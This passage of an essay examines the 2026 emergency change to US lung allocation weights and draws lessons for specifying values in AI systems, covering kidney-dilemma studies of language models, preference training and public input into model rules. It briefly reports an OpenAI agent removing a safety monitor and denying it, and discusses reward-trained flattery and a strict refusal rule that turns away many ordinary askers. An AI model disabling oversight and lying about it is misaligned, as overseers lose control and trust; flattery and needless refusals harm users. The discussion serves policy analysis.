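The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, 168 days after the vote. The public consultation ran for about six weeks, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). The OPTN could have held three consecutive consultations of that length between the vote and the start date. In 2023 it held a short consultation before correcting the blood type points. The delay doesn't prove that the board was wrong about the urgency in November, but it makes the decision to skip prior consultation much harder to defend.

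The agenda OPTN (2026) published for the board's first scheduled meeting after the consultation closed, on 16 July, had no lung item. The board is not known to have decided by early December whether to keep, amend or drop the change. If the board does nothing, the emergency policy expires in May 2027.

### What the new weights do

The weights still have to add up to 100%. With efficiency at 15%, the others share 85% instead of 90%, so the OPTN multiplied each by 85/90, or about 0.944.

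| Attribute | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 25% | 23.61% |
| Post-transplant survival | 25% | 23.61% |
| Blood type | 5% | 4.72% |
| Sensitisation | 5% | 4.72% |
| Height | 5% | 4.72% |
| Under 18 when listed | 20% | 18.89% |
| Prior living donor | 5% | 4.72% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

The ratios between the other attributes' weights stay the same, so two candidates at the same hospital keep their order. Waiting list survival, for example, still counts for five times as much as height. The weight on distance rises by half while the others shrink to 0.944 times their previous values, so distance counts for about 59% more relative to each of them (1.5 / 0.944 ≈ 1.59).

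Suppose Samir's hospital is fairly close to the donor and Tess's is farther away, so Samir's distance rating is 0.75 and Tess's is 0.50. But Tess has more points for urgency and the other attributes.

| | Samir | Tess |
|---|---|---|
| Other points, old weights | 37 | 40 |
| Distance points, old weights | 7.5 | 5 |
| **Old total** | **44.5** | **45** |
| Other points, new weights | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| Distance points, new weights | 11.3 | 7.5 |
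| **New total** | **46.2** | **45.3** |

The new weights put Samir ahead of Tess, who used to come first. Under the old weights, his advantage in distance could make up for a deficit of up to 2.5 points on everything else, and now it can make up for almost 4 of those points.

The same calculation applies to the 4.7-point lead that the 2023 correction gave type O candidates over type A candidates. An otherwise identical type A candidate used to need a distance rating at least 0.47 higher to overcome that lead, but 0.30 higher is now enough. Children have more protection, because being under 18 is still worth more than all the distance points combined.

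These examples keep the distance ratings fixed, but the OPTN also replaced the two old distance scales with one (HRSA, *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*). The 59% is the effect of the weight alone. With the new scale, the total effect depends on how far each hospital is from the donor.

Kaleekal defended the proportional cut as neutral because it singles out no group of patients. That is true of the formula, but the cut still affects some patients more than others. Suppose one candidate could accept lungs from most donors near home, while another's only suitable donor this year is 800 miles away. Both lose the same fraction of their other points, but only the second needs distance to count for little. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-typing laboratory, raised this concern on behalf of highly sensitised patients and said he had seen no modelling of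 what would happen to them.

These patients are also among those the 2023 score was supposed to help. According to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, the score appears to have improved access for short candidates, women and some sensitised patients, but type O and highly sensitised candidates remained at a disadvantage.

### Objections from doctors and patients

Directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington asked the OPTN to revoke the change, citing a study by Maryam Valapour and colleagues published in *CHEST* in May 2026. As the directors summarise it, West Coast hospitals already had about 30% fewer donors available than Midwestern ones, after adjustment for other differences. Applying the new weight and distance scale reduced availability in every region and more than doubled the gap between the best and worst placed hospitals.

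The wider gap is more informative than the lower availability. The weights don't determine how many people donate lungs, so lower availability everywhere need not mean fewer transplants everywhere. The study applied the new rules to estimate their effect on donor availability, and did not observe what happened to patients after 7 May. Still, its findings bear directly on the Final Rule, and the board did not have them when it voted.

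The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) strongly opposed both the change and the way the board made it. ISHLT (2026) argued that the OPTN had not shown that the problem still existed or that the new weight would solve it. It also argued that the board had acted before completing extra modelling the committee had asked for. The society wanted the board to reverse the change, or at least to finish and publish the modelling and then consult again. It also feared that the OPTN would use emergency powers in the same way for other organs.

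The society pointed out that out-of-sequence allocation of livers began to rise after wider sharing started in February 2020, as did that of kidneys after March 2021. Neither organ used a composite score, so the society concluded that the cause was wider sharing, not the scoring method. This argument may help the other side, because if sending organs farther leads staff to abandon the order, giving nearby hospitals more points is a reasonable thing to try. An SRTR representative had accepted that distance and out-of-sequence allocation were correlated, but warned that giving nearby hospitals more points might reduce access for short and type O candidates.

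Kaleekal made the best fairness argument for the change. He wrote that long journeys are hardest on small programmes, while rich ones can hire machines that keep lungs alive on the way. A rule that ignores distance may therefore favour patients at wealthy hospitals. Kaleekal and the West Coast directors were both concerned about unequal access, but their remedies would disadvantage different patients. Their own hospitals could also gain or lose from the outcome.

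Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution but wrote in a personal capacity, partly changed his position during the consultation. On 24 May he stressed the harm to equity. On 5 June, after reading other people's comments, he wrote that HRSA might be right. He thought the score had rewarded extreme illness and so encouraged hospitals to list patients and keep them alive when they were close to death. Giving distance more weight might weaken that incentive and leave more lungs for patients who came forward earlier. He accepted that deaths on the waiting list might rise temporarily, and he remained worried about type O candidates.

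Sinha's worry about incentives fits how hospitals responded to the heart rules, but his remedy is indirect. If urgency counts for too much, the obvious correction is to reduce its weight or flatten its scale. The proportional cut leaves urgency as strong as before relative to survival after transplant. His reason also differed from the board's, which was compliance with the match run. Someone can therefore support 15% without sharing the board's view of what the score is for.

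### What the template letters reveal

Most of the letters from patients and families shared the same text. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient organisation, offered a template that people could send in about a minute. Shortly before the consultation closed, nearly 350 people had used it, and the foundation hoped for more than 500. Its material gave 3 July as the deadline. The campaign also supplied sample social media posts for supporters to say they had urged the board to reverse the change.

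These letters are weak evidence that opinion has changed since the 2021 consultation, when hardly anyone opposed the original score. The campaign recruited only opponents, and no group is known to have organised supporters in the same way. Nobody knows how many people saw the appeal and ignored it, or why. The letters do show that several hundred people, many of them directly affected, cared enough to act.

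350 copies of one argument are little better evidence about the right weight than a single copy. Commenters who used the template asked the board to restore the earlier weights in full. The standard text had no option for people who would have accepted 12%, or who disliked the procedure but not the result. It also included the patient groups' claim that the change broke with decades of protocol by not consulting first, although after Holman's lawsuit the OPTN had also acted first and consulted later.

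The personal passages that people added are more informative. One writer represented patients with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that can destroy the lungs and also causes severe bleeding. Treating the bleeding often requires platelet transfusions, which can make patients sensitised to most donors and therefore harder to match. Like Clive Grawe's speech about kidney disease in Dallas, this passage gave policymakers information they couldn't have got by counting votes.

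Other passages show where the OPTN needed to explain itself better. A woman in Iowa who had received lungs in 1999 worried about people who live far from a transplant hospital. The score measures the distance from the donor's hospital to the transplant hospital, so patients don't lose points for living far away. A man in New Mexico who had waited more than three years wrote that the change would move him down the list. It will for some donors, but he might move up for a donor close to his hospital.

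An analyst could read every personal passage, group the letters by the reasons people give, and reply to each reason once. That would make better use of the consultation than a tally and give proper weight to a lone comment like Pattanayak's.

### Testing the process for fairness

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin considered how health insurers and public services could ration care when people disagree about the principles. They argued that people can accept a decision they dislike if the process meets four conditions. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant. People must be able to challenge a decision, and decision-makers must be able to revise it. Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions.

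The OPTN did fairly well at publishing its decision. It streamed the board meeting live and released the resolution, the vote and the committee's modelling. It did much worse at explaining its reasons. In a comment to the OPTN, LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, asked the board to acknowledge the committee's recommendation and explain why it had departed from it. Darren Lahrman, who signed the comment, was a board member. If even he found the explanation inadequate, patients probably did too.

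A fault on the OPTN's website also hid new comments for about two weeks, until a board member complained on 5 June. Members of the public would have struggled to check whether the change was working, because public data on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ were still in development (OPTN, 2026).

Keeping to the match run is a relevant reason, and so is placing organs efficiently, which the Final Rule requires. But a relevant aim can't justify a particular weight without some reason to expect that the weight will serve it. The simulations predicted shorter journeys and slightly fewer hospitals near the top of the list, but they could not predict whether staff would then follow the list. The OPTN told commenters that the change would not completely solve the problem. The board's interest in restarting work on other organs is harder to accept as a reason, since lung patients bear the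 risk and patients waiting for other organs would get the benefit.

One advantage of the emergency policy is that it expires unless the board votes again to keep it, and by then the board should have evidence from real patients. A permanent policy adopted after an ordinary consultation would have had no such deadline. However, revising the policy later can't undo a missed transplant. HRSA suggested that the first useful results would take about two months, but deaths on the lung waiting list are rare enough that a small increase could go undetected for much longer.

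The opportunity to challenge the decision was mostly a formality. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN on 24 February to ask when the change would start and why the board had overridden its experts. The Foundation reported receiving an acknowledgement but no answer. It resubmitted the letter on 13 April through the formal procedure for critical comments, and the change took effect less than four weeks later.

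The OPTN's structure makes Daniels and Sabin's last condition the hardest to meet. HRSA oversees the network and would normally insist on published reasons and a proper hearing, but here it had pressed for the change, so opponents were appealing to one of the parties to the dispute. Their remaining option was the courts, which helped Murnaghan and Holman when each could point to a rule that kept one identifiable patient from an organ. A candidate who loses out because distance now makes up 15% of the score would have trouble even discovering that this was the reason.

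## What carries over to specifying values for general AI systems

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude also have to decide how their systems should weigh values against each other. Like the OPTN, they collect people's judgements, turn them into written rules or training data, and revise the rules later. But a language model has to handle many different tasks. One user may want help with a tax form, and another may ask which of two patients should get a kidney.

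### Kidney dilemmas for language models

Researchers have asked language models to choose which patients should get a kidney, using surveys that people had already answered. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, released in 2025 and since revised, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since released much stronger models. The first prompt described kidney exchange. The model then chose one patient from each of a series of pairs, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

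In the first test, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and each model judged the same 14 pairs 60 times. When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally chose the patient who was younger or drank less, as most people had. They agreed with people less often about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer dependents.

The second test used the eight profiles from the kidney exchange survey. Every model's ranking matched people's on the top two and the bottom two, but many models gave drinking more weight than age, ranking a 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old who drank heavily. Some models decided by a single attribute, with the two DeepSeek models always choosing the younger patient and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always choosing the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, usually favouring the young but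 tending to choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

The third test used the pairs on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had changed their answers, and pairs with an obvious winner. Models and people agreed on the obvious pairs. On the others, most models often disagreed with the choice of the majority of people. These models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time.

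*Who Gets the Kidney?* treats such differences as misalignment. That is too strong when people split 53 to 47 between two patients and often change their own answers, because a model's choice of the less popular patient then barely conflicts with their views.

A better-supported finding is that the models' answers varied little. In the first test, about 17% of human answers went to the less popular patient in a pair, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, since a match run should also give the same result every time, but it matters when a doctor asks a model for advice and gets one confident answer to a question that divides the public. The researchers recommend showing several plausible answers and how common each one is.

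The models also rarely used a coin-flip option, which people chose in almost a third of their answers. Offering other ways to abstain, such as "I need more information", made little difference.

To bring the models' choices closer to people's, the researchers fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 30 choices from each of 132 people. They then tested the models on ten more choices from each person. Qwen-3-14B improved most. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when people had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin instead. A simple decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well, with 78% and 64%.

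Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but usually not in the cases where people did. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A developer who checked only whether a model could express doubt would not have noticed this mismatch.

### When models refuse to blame the patient

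Three of the same researchers later found models that chose at random most of the time. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 newer models, some both with and without the option of reasoning at length before answering. The question involved two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of smoking, drug use or heavy drinking. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models that reasoned first did so only 9.4% of the time, and those that didn't did so 24.7% of the time.

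The models rated the patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as people did (4.42). But they rated it unfair to decide on that basis (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people). They also excused patients who couldn't have known about the risk, which made little difference to people's answers.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier coin-flip results to the scenario, in which the two patients were otherwise identical and the description ruled out any medical effect of the habit. Rewording the random option as a coin flip changed nothing. Newer models may also behave differently. Either way, the results don't establish that language models are decisive or indecisive about organs in general. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) required eleven models to choose one action in each of a series of dilemmas about rare diseases. It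 found that they put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient, whereas models in the kidney pairs had given extra weight to years of life gained.

Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the gap between models and people without endorsing either side. Organ policy gives a reason for that caution, because the Final Rule doesn't mention blame. A model that doesn't penalise a former smoker is therefore arguably closer to US policy than most survey participants are. Whether the model counts as aligned depends on whether its developer compares it with the survey or the regulation.

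### How choices between replies train a language model

Developers commonly train language models on choices between pairs of replies. They fit a model that gives each reply a reward, then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, note that many of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model. Written with rewards, it is

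P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where the reward r is the logarithm of the score p in the kidney survey. The reward therefore has the same weakness as the kidney scores, since it measures how widely people agree and not how much better one reply is.

Training can then exaggerate the majority's view. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt reply, A, and 40% prefer a gentle one, B. The difference in reward is ln(60/40), or 0.41. In the standard setup, training increases the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. The optimal model multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales. If both replies were equally likely at first, the model would give A 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1, so the 40% who wanted a gentle reply would almost never get one.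 This may partly explain why the models' kidney answers varied so little, although those experiments didn't examine how the models had been trained.

Unstable answers distort the reward in the other direction by shrinking the differences in reward between replies. The size of these differences matters in training, unlike in the kidney tie-breaks, because a reply that loses reward on one criterion can gain it back on another.

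The result also depends on which replies are compared. Suppose we add a third reply, C, that is a slightly worse copy of B, the gentle one. Everyone prefers B to C, and nobody changes their mind about A.

| Order of preference | People |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 60 |
| B, then C, then A | 40 |

If everyone compares every pair, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. The Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins when all pairs come up equally often, so B gets the highest reward, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. The AHP can go wrong in the same way when someone adds a copy of an option.

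Vincent Conitzer, who worked on the kidney exchange survey, thinks developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to address such problems. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who pool feedback are already making collective decisions, so they should decide deliberately who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. Some voting rules, for instance, guarantee that adding copies of an option can't change which of the others wins.

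The example with the copied reply supports their case. But the theory also shows that no rule has every desirable property, so someone still has to decide which ones to give up. Most of the theory assumes a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can write an endless number of replies.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues against aligning AI systems with human preferences, because preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and some values can't be compared on a single scale. It proposes that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

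The kidney research gives some support to the case for role-based standards. The survey scores didn't show whether people marked down heavy drinkers because of blame or prognosis, and a role-based standard would have to specify which reason counts. Keswani and colleagues make a related argument from their interviews, that an AI system should match how people reach a moral judgement as well as the judgement itself. But standards conflict too. The people who negotiated the 2014 kidney rules agreed that both fairness and benefit mattered, and still had to decide how many years of life to give up for fairness.

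### How AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic, which develops Claude, trained a model partly on rules from the public in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The experiment used constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on statements that included 1,127 of one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, hateful or unclear statements, and others they considered unsuitable, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, 275 statements remained.

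To protect minorities, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 95% of one group agreed and 50% of the other, the statement scored 0.475 and failed. With 86% agreement in both groups, it scored 0.74 and passed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That seems only partly right, since a statement could have a large majority overall and still fail because too few people in one group agreed. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection.

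The researchers had set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The resulting model showed less social bias on nine measures than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well at language and mathematics. These tests don't establish that the model followed the public's rules, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle. The model was an experiment, but Anthropic added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, according to the Claude 3 model card (2024).

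OpenAI compared the public's preferences with an existing document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US, to rank four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the text of the Spec.

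OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or wrong in principle. They were less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users can't override, so the public had the least influence over those rules. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

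OpenAI's staff also control ordinary revisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that people from across the company approve the final version. The largest recent revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI retired most of its detailed rules on style and wrote new guidance on context and social norms. OpenAI had already published the revision when it asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

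The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of all five values but points out that they often conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This fits the survey evidence, where pairs of patients with an obvious winner revealed nothing about the weights.

### Where the two kinds of system differ

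Organ allocation is in many ways an easier problem.

| | Organ allocation | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank candidates for an organ | Whatever users ask for |
| Considerations | A short, published list of attributes | No fixed list |
| Outcomes | Transplants and deaths, which public bodies count | Often nothing that anyone records |
| People affected | Mostly patients in one country | Users in many countries, and others affected by what they do |
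| Final say | A body with legal authority | The company that owns the system |

None of the organ studies tested whether their lessons apply to general AI systems, so most arguments that they do are inferences. However, OpenAI reached some similar conclusions from its own survey.

### Which considerations may count

Asking people first which facts should count kept race out of the kidney exchange scores. Anthropic's participants could also raise their own concerns, while OpenAI's mostly responded to prompts the company selected. The case for asking first seems at least as strong for AI, because a company that writes all the questions may never learn what it left out.

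The answers would be harder to use, though, partly because the same fact can be irrelevant to one task and essential to another. Someone's age shouldn't affect how politely a model replies, but it may affect a safe dose of medicine. A kidney score also can't use race if nobody enters it, whereas a language model processes everything in a request and may infer a person's ethnicity from a name. Asking first would probably work best for narrow uses, such as screening job applications, where a company can list what the model may use and test whether changing anything else alters the result.

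### Repeating questions and showing consequences

Keswani and colleagues point out that standard preference learning assumes stable preferences. People's answers in the kidney surveys changed, which gives good reason to doubt that assumption. OpenAI lists a similar limitation of its own survey, which didn't capture how people's views change over time.

A developer with many thousands of comparisons can't repeat them all, and may not need to. If people's mistakes are random, a large number of answers will usually still show which reply more people prefer. Repetition would be more useful for a small set of contested rules, such as when a model should refuse a request.

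OpenAI also found that participants judged each reply in isolation. They could say whether they liked a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a model sent such messages to millions of people. The lung exercise had the same flaw.

Suppose a company is deciding whether its model should refuse certain questions about medicines. Of every 1,000 people who ask, 5 want to harm someone. A strict rule would stop 4 of those 5 but also turn away 200 people with ordinary questions. People will probably favour the strict rule if they see only a dangerous request, but they might not if they see how many people of each kind it would turn away.

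Reliable numbers to show participants are hard to get. The OPTN can run simulations with records of real donors and candidates, and its simulations were still wrong about type O patients. An AI company can count refusals by running a model on old requests, but it can't see what people did with the replies or whether people who were refused found the same information elsewhere. If the company can't estimate a total, showing participants none is better than showing them an invented one.

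### What the system is trained to achieve

The UK liver score did not count anything that happened after five years, and better data about the first five years would not have changed that. Training on people's ratings has a comparable limit, because someone who rates a reply on the spot judges how good it looks, not how useful the advice is a month later, so a model can earn a high reward by flattering people. OpenAI's revised Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

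Researchers can check the liver score by comparing its predictions with how long patients lived. There is no equivalent record of whether a chatbot has supported "human agency", one of OpenAI's five values, and people may disagree about what would count. A company could ask users a month later, but their answers would be more ratings rather than a measured outcome like survival.

A simpler test, changing one fact about a case and comparing the results, carries over well. Someone exposed the liver score's mistake about cancer by entering the same patient with and without the disease. Hosseini and colleagues similarly varied only whether a patient could have known about a health risk. Outsiders can run such tests on any model they can use, even if the company won't explain how it trained the model.

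### Expecting people to game the rules

A user who falsely claims to be a doctor to get information from a chatbot is doing much the same as the German hospitals that reported dialysis that never took place. An auditor can check a hospital's dialysis records, but a chatbot usually can't check who is typing. The user also gains much less from a single false claim than a patient gains from a liver transplant, although the total harm across millions of conversations could still be large.

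People can also try to influence the rules themselves. The theorem that voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences applies to chatbot rules as much as to lung weights. In Anthropic's experiment, a group could have blocked a rule by voting against it together, because the method multiplied the two groups' levels of agreement. Huang and colleagues made people vote on up to 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense but wouldn't stop an organised campaign like the one over the lung score. It is an open question whether people have gamed preference training this way. The organ cases show only that people have reason to when the stakes are high.

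Organ allocation doesn't show us how to handle a system that behaves strategically. Hospitals may manipulate a match run, but the software that produces it doesn't try to avoid scrutiny. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's autonomous agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Even a perfect specification of the public's values would not have prevented this.

### Who may change the rules of an AI system

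OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, much as the OPTN publishes its allocation weights. OpenAI argues that written rules will still matter when models are much more capable, because intelligence can't settle which trade-offs are right and people can't debate an unwritten boundary. The kidney consultation supports the second point, since hospitals and lawyers found serious problems only after the committee had published detailed proposals.

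Publishing a rule doesn't give anyone the power to challenge it. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from a level that only the company can change to one that users can override. Mowshowitz disliked the change, though he cited an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that the change would make no practical difference. He could compare the two versions because both were public, but he had no formal way to object. Lung patients who opposed the 2026 weights did have formal channels, including a complaints procedure, a government department and the courts, but they still struggled to get an answer.

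An AI company could adopt some of the OPTN's better practices without waiting for a law. It could consult people before changing an important rule, publish its reasons for rejecting their advice, and give any emergency change an expiry date. New models may arrive too quickly for long consultations, so the company would need to decide in advance which rule changes are important enough to wait for one. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe that developers have had little independent guidance on writing model specs, and offer some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

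The remaining gap is enforcement. If a company ignores its own procedure, a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor, which a lung transplant candidate can't do. But switching isn't an option for a job applicant when an employer screens applications with the company's model, because the applicant didn't choose the model and may not know the employer used one.
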